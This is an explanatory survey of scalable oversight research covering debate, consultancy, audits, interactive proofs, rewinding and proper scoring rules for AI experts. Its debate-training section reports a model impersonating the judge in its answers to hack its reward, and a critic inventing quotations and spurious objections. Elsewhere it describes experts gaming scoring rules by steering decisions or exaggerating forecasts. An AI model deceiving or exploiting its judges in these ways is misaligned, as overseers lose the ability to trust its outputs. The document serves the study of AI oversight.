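In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations, and writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. They were least accurate when they saw only the story. Accuracy was highest when they also saw the quotations, and adding the arguments brought no clear benefit.

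The two arguments did not respond to each other, so neither could expose a weakness in the other. A follow-up paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Its 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgement. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. When judges had a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was 13% to 14% with or without arguments. None of the differences was statistically significant. Judges who could search the story themselves already did fairly well, which left little room for the arguments to help.

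### Why hiding the text changed the result

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed judges only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate, although Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that it worked with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later found that debate between models helped weaker judges, and that the judges' accuracy rose further when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

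Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weak models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and images, where the judges lacked reasoning ability rather than access to a text. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

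*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage also shrinks in the story experiments when the judge can see the story, so some of the benefit seems to come from finding evidence rather than judging it better. If a debater claims that the captain died in chapter two, an opponent can refute this immediately by quoting him speaking in chapter five, because the judge knows the quotation is real. A faulty step in a proof can rarely be refuted so quickly, because the judge has to understand why it fails, and the debater defending it can add more reasoning that the judge also finds hard to follow. The results with hidden stories are therefore encouraging for the parts of a question that a document can settle, such as how many patients in a trial developed halos.

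The other reason the results differ is how often the consultant is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of a consultant's arguments for right answers and 70% of those for wrong ones. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is (0.95 + 0.30) / 2, or 62.5%. If the consultant is wrong only 10% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 88.5%. Debate with 80% accuracy looks much better than consultancy in the first case and worse in the second, although the judge is equally gullible in both.

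A more useful measure for training is how much an expert gains by arguing for the truth. The consultant in this example persuades the judge 95% of the time when arguing for the truth and 70% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference of 25 percentage points. In the debate, the expert with the right answer wins 80% of the time and the one with the wrong answer 20%, a difference of 60 points. Neither difference depends on how often the experimenter assigns the wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy with assigned answers as a benchmark and proposed measuring how strongly a protocol rewards honesty over deception.

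It also describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael objected that the AI judge in an earlier study had been far too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong in 50 of 100 cases, a judge that accepts 90 of its answers must accept at least 40 wrong ones, so the judge can be right in at most 60 cases.

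In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. They also trained a model to debate about hidden stories by arguing against itself. The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. According to Michael, no other protocol they tested, including extra versions of consultancy, showed a significant improvement of this kind. The objection to the judge, though reasonable, doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. People also did worse when judging human consultants than when judging debates, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report that many of their errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the same story could have quoted that evidence.

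### Laypeople and disputed facts

People usually have an opinion before they judge a factual dispute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it before and after reading AI arguments. Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups improved by about seven points. With consultancy, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. When the consultant disagreed with their initial view, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A single persuasive adviser can evidently talk people out of a correct belief, and in this experiment adding an opponent prevented that.

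A later experiment found a larger gain from debate, though from a lower starting point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges knew little about the field, but the debaters had no hidden text to quote. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

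Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But a judge choosing between two statements at random would be right half the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, who would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time by guessing. So the debates corrected some false beliefs without making the judges reliable. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

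Combining judges' answers by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often.

When weaker models replaced people as judges, debate did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had few errors for debate to correct and more right answers that a persuasive debater could talk them out of. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how model judges perform on questions they cannot answer.

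### Judges who see everything but reason less well

Elasky and colleagues studied that case with hard programming and logic problems. An expert model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge was a weaker model that saw the full problem and solution. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the expert argued without a critic. The expert always defended its own solution, so the share of wrong answers was not set artificially.

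They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones. A judge who approves everything gets a low score even when most solutions are right. The last column of the table gives the change in points from adding the critic.

| Task | Expert and critic | Judge | Expert solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
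| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which judges benefited. The larger Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B were each about nine points ahead of their judges, yet the critic helped only the Qwen judge. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions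 from wrong ones. Those judges also did less checking once they had a critique, and treated the objection as an opinion.

Most of the benefit came from approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake. One critique was enough, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the more capable models were also the ones that benefited. A related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), reports gains in mathematics too, provided the judge is above a certain level of capability. This condition is a concern for scalable oversight, because the judges too weak to check a criticism need help most.

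### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured ability gaps in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. When two players' ratings differ by g points, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)),

which is 24% for a gap of 200 and 9% for a gap of 400. They tested oversight in four settings, which were the party game Mafia, debate, hidden backdoors in code, and war games. As Elasky and colleagues summarise the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success in all of them declined as the overseen system became stronger.

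These success rates are for nested oversight, in which each system helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. In an invented example, a person has to oversee a system 800 points stronger, using a protocol that gives the weaker side an advantage worth 400 points. Overseeing the system directly succeeds 9% of the time. With one intermediate system, each of the two stages covers 400 points and succeeds half the time, so the whole chain succeeds 25% of the time. Four stages of 200 points succeed 33% of the time, but eight stages of 100 points succeed only 27% of the time, because the chain fails if any stage fails. Without the protocol's advantage, direct oversight would succeed about 1% of the time, and adding stages would only lower that. Adding stages therefore helps only with a good protocol, and the gaps between stages still need to be small.

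### Training models by debate

In most of these experiments, the experts stayed the same. Training them is a harder test because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against. In a comparison run, the judge voted on Alice's answers without any criticism from Bob. In both runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

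Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The stability is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

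In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer until he won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

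The researchers weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge. Replying had not helped her with the normal judge, which agrees with the finding that rebuttals add little when the judge can already check a critique.

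A separate test used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to recognise wrong solutions well, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. So an expert who knows the truth may be unable to convince a weaker judge of it. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Bob's conduct matters less because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. His exaggerations are acceptable as long as they force her to give better answers. This may be enough for mathematics, but someone who asks about LASIK would also want to know whether Alice had learned to give the best advice or the advice that is hardest to attack.

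### From questions with an answer key to questions without one

Failures carry over to open-ended questions more easily than successes do. A judge who is swayed by long critiques on mathematics problems, or who repeats objections without checking them, has no obvious reason to do better on questions without an answer key, where wrong critiques are harder to detect. Evidence that neither expert can fake should also remain valuable. In a debate about LASIK, an expert could quote a trial report to settle how common halos are, much as debaters quoted the hidden stories, but no quotation would settle how the patient should weigh halos against wearing glasses.

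The successes are harder to extend. An answer key exists only because somebody could settle the question, and that may be why an honest expert can show where an opponent is wrong. Questions that nobody can settle may more often lead to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither expert can locate. The experimenter also decides what the judge lacks. A judge who cannot see a story could understand it if shown it, whereas people overseeing a more capable system may lack concepts that nobody knows how to supply. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and experts had similar architectures and training, so a gap between people and a far more capable system could cause different kinds of failure.

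Researchers also use the answer key to adjust the rules of the debate, which the final accuracy figure does not show. When accuracy collapsed in early runs without a word limit, they changed the rules. Developers training a model to write AI risk assessments could see the critic winning every debate but could not measure whether the assessments were getting better or worse. They would have to choose the word limit on mathematics problems and hope that it also suits risk assessments.

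A judge's accuracy on a test is also weak evidence about rare errors. A judge that makes no mistakes on 300 questions could still have a true error rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An expert that misleads the judge only on a few important questions might go undetected. Mistakes in the answer key add to the uncertainty. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the available tests were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, so a score of 95% could come from a perfect judge or from one that makes mistakes of its own.

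The original sandwiching design comes closer to testing open-ended questions because experts grade the finished work instead of comparing it with an answer key. In an example Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people without medical training try to make a model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians could then examine the advice, including how it handles uncertainty and whether it includes questions about the patient's circumstances. Such a test is expensive, and it works only for questions where experts can reliably recognise good work.

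Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a cheaper substitute, in which small models debate before a small judge, and a much stronger model that takes no part in the training grades the results. This would show whether the small judge's verdicts drift away from the stronger model's. It would miss any error that both judges make, and two language models may well both overrate confident, detailed answers.

Research finished after a model's training data ends could supply answers that neither the experts nor the judge has seen. For example, two experts might argue about whether a method that detects deception in small models also works in larger ones, when a team has already run the experiment but the models cannot look up the result. The judge would have to weigh incomplete evidence, as in real research, and the researchers would not have to wait years for an outcome. But such a test can include only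 questions that experiments have already been able to answer, and a new result may be wrong. The test could show whether debate helps people predict the next experiment on existing models, but there would still be no answer key for questions about the safety of a system more capable than any of them.

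## Random checks on a single expert and payment on later outcomes

In debate, a second expert does most of the checking and must find the flaws in an answer and get a weaker judge to recognize them. An asker can also use a single expert, either by thoroughly investigating a random few of its answers or by waiting to see how good they turn out to be. Either way, the asker doesn't have to judge the expert by how convincing it sounds, but these methods work only when an investigation or a later outcome can reveal the truth.

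### How often to audit

Suppose a bad answer that nobody detects earns the expert g more than a good one, including any effort it saves. If an audit exposes the bad answer, the expert ends up P worse off than with a good one. When the asker audits a random share a of all answers, a bad answer earns on average

(1 − a)g − aP

more than a good one. Honesty pays if this is negative, so a must exceed g / (g + P). With g = 1 and P = 9, the asker must audit more than 10% of the answers. With P = 99, just over 1% is enough.

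If an audit exposes a bad answer only half the time, the asker has to audit more than 20% of answers instead of 10%. Audits can also wrongly mark good answers as bad. If they do so 5% of the time, an honest expert facing a 20% audit rate and a penalty of 9 loses 0.09 per answer on average, and an expert who may decline to answer will avoid questions that earn less than that. The expert must also be unable to predict which answers the asker will audit. An asker who audits long reports but never short ones gives the expert no reason to be honest in short ones, so the condition has to hold separately for every kind of answer that the expert can tell apart.

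### Training on audited answers

Suppose that during training the developer audits each answer with probability a, and an audit reveals the answer's true score r. The developer can reward the model with r / a if the answer was audited and with zero otherwise. The average reward is then a × r / a = r, the same as if the developer had audited every answer, so the reward is unbiased but noisier. If good answers score +1, bad ones score −1 and both are equally common, auditing 10% of answers raises the variance of the reward from 1 to 10, and the developer needs ten times as many answers for the same precision.

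When every answer has the same chance, a, of being audited, dividing by a only changes the size of the training steps. The division matters when the chances differ. For example, an auditor might examine half of the answers that look suspicious and 5% of the rest, which gives weights of 2 and 20. Without these weights, training would give the suspicious answers ten times their proper influence relative to the rest.

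A developer can reduce the noise by also having a cheap judge give every answer a score, J. An unaudited answer earns J, and an audited one earns J + (r − J) / a. With 10% audits, a bad answer that the judge wrongly scores +1 earns +1 90% of the time and −19 10% of the time, which averages to −1, its true score. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the variance is 4.6 instead of 10. The reduction is smaller if training makes convincing errors more common, because the judge and the auditors then disagree more often.

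None of this helps if the auditors cannot determine the truth. Three eye surgeons with the patient's records and an afternoon to check them would probably notice that an adviser had misquoted a clinic's complication rate. But if the auditors share a misconception with the judge, they will miss the errors that follow from it, and no penalty can make up for that. Similarly, a long investigation of an AI risk assessment could uncover a misreported test. But if the investigators cannot establish whether the system is safe, training on their verdicts teaches the expert to satisfy them.

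### Making the expert prepare the check

An auditor who has to redo the work can audit very little. Theoretical computer science offers an alternative called an interactive proof, in which the expert does most of the work needed to make a claim checkable. The expert, a powerful "prover", makes the claim, and a weak "verifier" asks questions chosen partly at random before accepting or rejecting it. A protocol is complete if an honest prover can get true claims accepted, and sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of getting a false one accepted.

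Researchers first applied this idea to language models as a training method. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran the school mathematics experiment that Leike described in his talk. One model played both the helpful and the "sneaky" prover, depending on its instructions. Each round began by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds. The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could test soundness only against the attacks they tried, whereas the 2026 protocols have proofs that cover every possible prover.

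### Spot checks and rewinding

*How to Avoid Debate* treats a hard question as a computation that sometimes requires a person's judgement. Suppose a model reads 10,000 company records to decide whether the company has a general safety problem, and a program combines 10,000 small judgements into a conclusion. The expert predicts what a person would say about each record, and the verifier asks a person about a few randomly chosen records. Established methods can confirm that the program turns the predictions into the stated conclusion.

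This works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements cannot change the conclusion. If it can withstand changes to 5% of them, a false conclusion requires more than 500 false predictions. Checking 59 predictions at random then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, and 59 checks would also be enough for a million records.

Many important conclusions are not robust in this sense. If a single record can show that the company broke the law, an expert can hide the breach by lying about only that record, and 59 random checks would find the lie 0.6% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against isolated mistakes. But with three people for each record, two false predictions out of 30,000 would still be enough to hide the breach. No protocol can avoid this difficulty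 in general, because when a conclusion depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

Spot checks also fail if the expert can adjust its predictions after learning which ones the verifier will examine. A developer can prevent this because it controls the machine the expert runs on. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the model's state as soon as the model has settled its predictions. The verifier then asks for one prediction, restores the saved state and asks for another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot fit its second answer to the first. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

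Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits, replacing the person with a small classifier that saw six pixels of an image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The claim to be checked was that most of a large number of these partial views supported a certain digit. As the number of views grew from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's typical number of queries to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. At the larger sizes, the prover needed about 60 times as much computing time as counting the votes directly. The researchers had selected images with clear majorities, and they note that the verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling views. The test shows that the protocol runs at large scale, but it did not involve a language model or a person.

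Both protocols assume that human judgement defines the right answer to each small question. The person never has to follow the whole argument, and robustness prevents a few mistakes from changing the result. But if people systematically misjudge a certain kind of record, the verifier will confirm a conclusion that contains their mistake.

### Allowing for a verifier who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues give the person a harder role. In their protocol for deliberation between a person and a language model, the person is the verifier, chooses what to check and may carry out a check badly. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, so an explanation that merely sounds good counts for nothing:

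1. The model makes a claim, which stays fixed during the review.
2. The person asks for a detail and checks it.
3. A failed check ends the review with a rejection.
4. Each passed check adds a known amount of evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold set in advance.
5. If the person runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim.

Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest probability that they do carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

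1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. If the person accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, whatever the model outputs and however it adapts.

In one of the paper's examples, an organiser reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as never booking a speaker for two sessions at once. A faulty schedule may violate only one of them, so a random check has a 1% chance of finding the fault. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, and any of them could mistakenly reject a sound schedule. The protocol's guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is only the probability that every check is correct, which is practically zero for 332 checks at 90% reliability. Even at 99.9% reliability, it is only about 74%.

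Stronger checks make the protocol usable. A person can check the product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human reliability, a person who runs five such checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. A person who spends the same total effort doing the whole multiplication by hand accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because there are more chances to make a mistake in one long calculation.

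Nobody has measured these reliability figures in people, and they would have to hold even when the model presents accurate details in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier, without prescribed checks or a threshold. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right. The guarantees also cover only claims that are definitely true or false, so they don't apply to judgments such as how much halos should matter to a patient.

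### Scoring a forecast

When no check can settle a question now, a later outcome may. In that case, an expert can state a probability, and the asker can pay according to what happens. The payment rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose an expert believes there is an 80% chance that a patient will be satisfied with LASIK. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient is satisfied and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, so the table lists them as losses and compares them with the plain difference.

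| Forecast | Brier loss if satisfied | Brier loss if not | Expected Brier loss | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the Brier score, the expert does best by saying 0.8. Under the plain difference, they do best by claiming certainty. For any belief p and forecast r, the expected Brier loss is

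(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when r equals p. The true belief is therefore the single best report, and a rule with this property is called strictly proper.

The second term rewards research. An expert who knows nothing about the patient and says 0.5 expects a loss of 0.25. If an examination would move their belief to either 0.8 or 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.16. At €1,000 per unit of loss, the examination is worth €90 to the expert. If the examination costs more than that, the asker can raise the rate.

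For LASIK, the expert could forecast whether the patient would choose to have the surgery again when asked five years later. The expert would have to wait five years to be paid, and the patient's answer would not show whether they would have been just as happy with glasses.

Alternatively, the expert could forecast the verdict of a costly review. An asker might convene a panel of specialists for a random 5% of questions and multiply the expert's loss on those questions by 20. The asker then gets an honest forecast of the panel's verdict on every question but pays for a panel on only about one question in twenty. However, the expert is forecasting the panel's verdict rather than the truth, so if the panel would wrongly declare a dangerous AI system safe, the expert scores best by predicting that verdict.

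Honesty also requires that the expert gain nothing from the forecast except the score. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study experts who want approval to act. Suppose a surgeon may operate only if they forecast at least a 90% chance of success, but believes the chance is 80%. Saying 90% raises their expected loss by just 0.01, so they will exaggerate if the operation is worth more to them than that. Lovén and colleagues prove that every approval rule based on stated confidence has this effect to some degree. One remedy they propose is to separate forecasting from acting, for instance by asking a surgeon who will not perform the operation. An expert who can influence the outcome may also act to make a forecast come true. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which reward a forecaster only for influence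 that the asker would welcome.

### When the forecast decides what happens

Advice creates a further difficulty, because the asker acts on it and sees the outcome of only one option. Suppose an expert forecasts a patient's satisfaction with surgery and with glasses, the patient chooses the option with the higher forecast, and the expert is paid more when that option's Brier loss is lower. The expert believes the patient has a 70% chance of being satisfied with surgery and a 10% chance with glasses. Honest forecasts lead to surgery and an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the expert instead forecasts a 0% chance for surgery, the patient chooses glasses, the false forecast is never tested, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The expert therefore gains by steering the patient towards the worse option, because its outcome is easier to predict.

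A different scoring rule would not solve this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty under any scoring rule. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that this happens because the asker can observe the result of only one decision.

The known remedy comes from decision markets, in which several experts forecast the results of each option. The asker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the expert's loss by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the patient chooses the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. The table shows what each option adds to the expert's expected loss.

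| Expert's forecasts | Surgery | Glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.7 and 0.1) | 0.95 × 0.21 / 0.95 = 0.21 | 0.05 × 0.09 / 0.05 = 0.09 | 0.30 |
| False about surgery (0 and 0.1) | 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.05 = 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.09 / 0.95 = 0.09 | 0.79 |

The probabilities cancel, as they do with audits, so the expert does best by being honest about both options. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses such payments to train learning programs. The asker can choose at random less often, but at a rate of 1% the loss in those cases must be multiplied by 100, which makes payments erratic.

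For surgery, the remedy means that a few patients have a permanent operation that their adviser considers wrong for them. Randomising only in the harmless direction, by sometimes keeping glasses when the forecasts favour surgery, is not enough, because the expert could still avoid any test of a forecast about surgery by making it low. With AI systems, the developer would occasionally have to deploy one that was forecast to be dangerous. If each such system had a 1% chance of deployment, a developer that assessed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of deploying at least one. An expert who knows that the developer will never deploy such a system has the same incentives as without randomisation. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes the incentive problem as a hurdle to using decision markets even for construction projects and loans.

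Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random choices by scoring the forecast against something the asker can see whatever they decide. For example, the asker might hold a sealed second opinion that is favourable two thirds of the time when surgery would succeed and one third of the time when it would not. An expert who believes surgery has an 80% chance of success should forecast a favourable opinion with a probability of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The asker can work back from 0.6 to 0.8, choose the better option every time and pay the expert after opening the second opinion.

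This method gives the expert a weaker incentive, since a given exaggeration costs the expert only a ninth as much as it would against the real outcome. The second opinion must also be independent of the expert's information, apart from what both reveal about the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method only in simulations. In an AI risk assessment, the sealed evidence could be the result of a test that the expert has not seen. But if unsafe systems pass the test as often as safe ones, even a perfect forecast of the result gives no information about whether the system is safe.

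### Training on forecasts that have come due

Forecasting news events avoids most of these problems, because the events resolve within months and a model's forecast rarely affects them. Developers can therefore use the Brier score directly as a reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites early improvements of 5% to 10% in the score. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) achieved a larger gain, improving a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. The trained model outperformed one from the same family with seven times as many parameters. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions, with rewards given as the questions resolve, and reports gains over eight consecutive days.

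In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to find its own evidence. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, each time searching a news archive limited to articles available on that date. The 1,028 training events came from the prediction market Polymarket, and all of them happened after the original model's release, so it could not have memorised the results. On new events, the model's top choice was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than in the LASIK example because the questions often have several possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the original model. Training improved both the model's search for evidence and its ability to turn that evidence into probabilities.

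The choice among proper scoring rules seems to matter less than using one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several on 965 new questions, and every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original model. Questions that call for a name or phrase need more than a proper rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions made from news articles and found that adding a reward for correct answers worked better than the Brier score alone. The suggested reason is that the Brier score adds little reward for a correct answer given with low confidence, which gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions.

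Details of the training program can undo the rule's incentive for honest forecasts. A common method compares several forecasts of the same event and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and the model's forecasts vary slightly around it. Their Brier scores differ four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The division therefore cuts the relative weight of cases where the event doesn't happen to a quarter of what it should be. By a formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, training then pushes the model towards 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%. Once the model gets there, the same formula gives an even higher target. Ye and colleagues leave out the division in their own training, and restoring it made the probabilities worse while hardly changing which outcome the model considered most likely. *Advancing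 Event Forecasting* had already warned that long training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

Learning from outcomes also takes many cases. If the true chance of an event is 80%, an expert who says 80% has an expected Brier loss only 0.01 lower than one who says 70%, and it takes about 250 resolved cases to tell them apart reliably. News supplies thousands of cases, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that some resolved questions may appear in a model's original training data, which would make the model's forecasts look better than they are.

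A clinic with old records could train a LASIK adviser without waiting five years, by showing the model only what doctors knew before each operation. But the records would show only how each patient's chosen option turned out, and people who chose surgery may differ from those who didn't in ways the records omit. A developer could similarly train a model to forecast which AI systems will cause incidents within six months of release. But its training data would cover only systems that someone considered safe enough to release, and would include no examples of the kinds of catastrophe that have not yet happened.

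## Scoring experts against one another

Audits and payment on later outcomes work only if somebody eventually discovers the truth. When nobody can, an asker can still put the same question to several experts and pay each according to how their report relates to the others. If two surgeons separately examine the same patient's eye, their views should tend to agree, and the asker can base scores on this.

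The simplest rule rewards experts for giving the same answer. In a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, two players saw the same picture and earned points when their labels matched. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such schemes, points out that this favours common knowledge. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", since the other player probably doesn't know the species. A surgeon scored this way would likewise keep quiet about an unusual risk that colleagues had probably missed.

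### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 to improve on matching. The asker treats each report as a forecast of what another expert will report and scores that forecast.

Suppose surgery is equally likely to be good or bad for a patient. Each expert privately sees a signal, "good" or "bad", which is right 80% of the time, and the experts make their mistakes independently. For an expert who sees "good", the probability that a peer also sees "good" is

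0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The asker converts each expert's report into a forecast of what the peer will say. A report of "good" counts as a 68% forecast that the peer will say "good", and a report of "bad" counts as a 32% forecast. The asker then applies the Brier score to the forecast. If the peer is honest, an expert who saw "good" has an expected loss of 0.218 for reporting "good" and 0.347 for reporting "bad".

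The rule also rewards effort, as scoring forecasts on real outcomes does, because an expert who doesn't examine the patient has an expected loss of 0.282 whatever they say.

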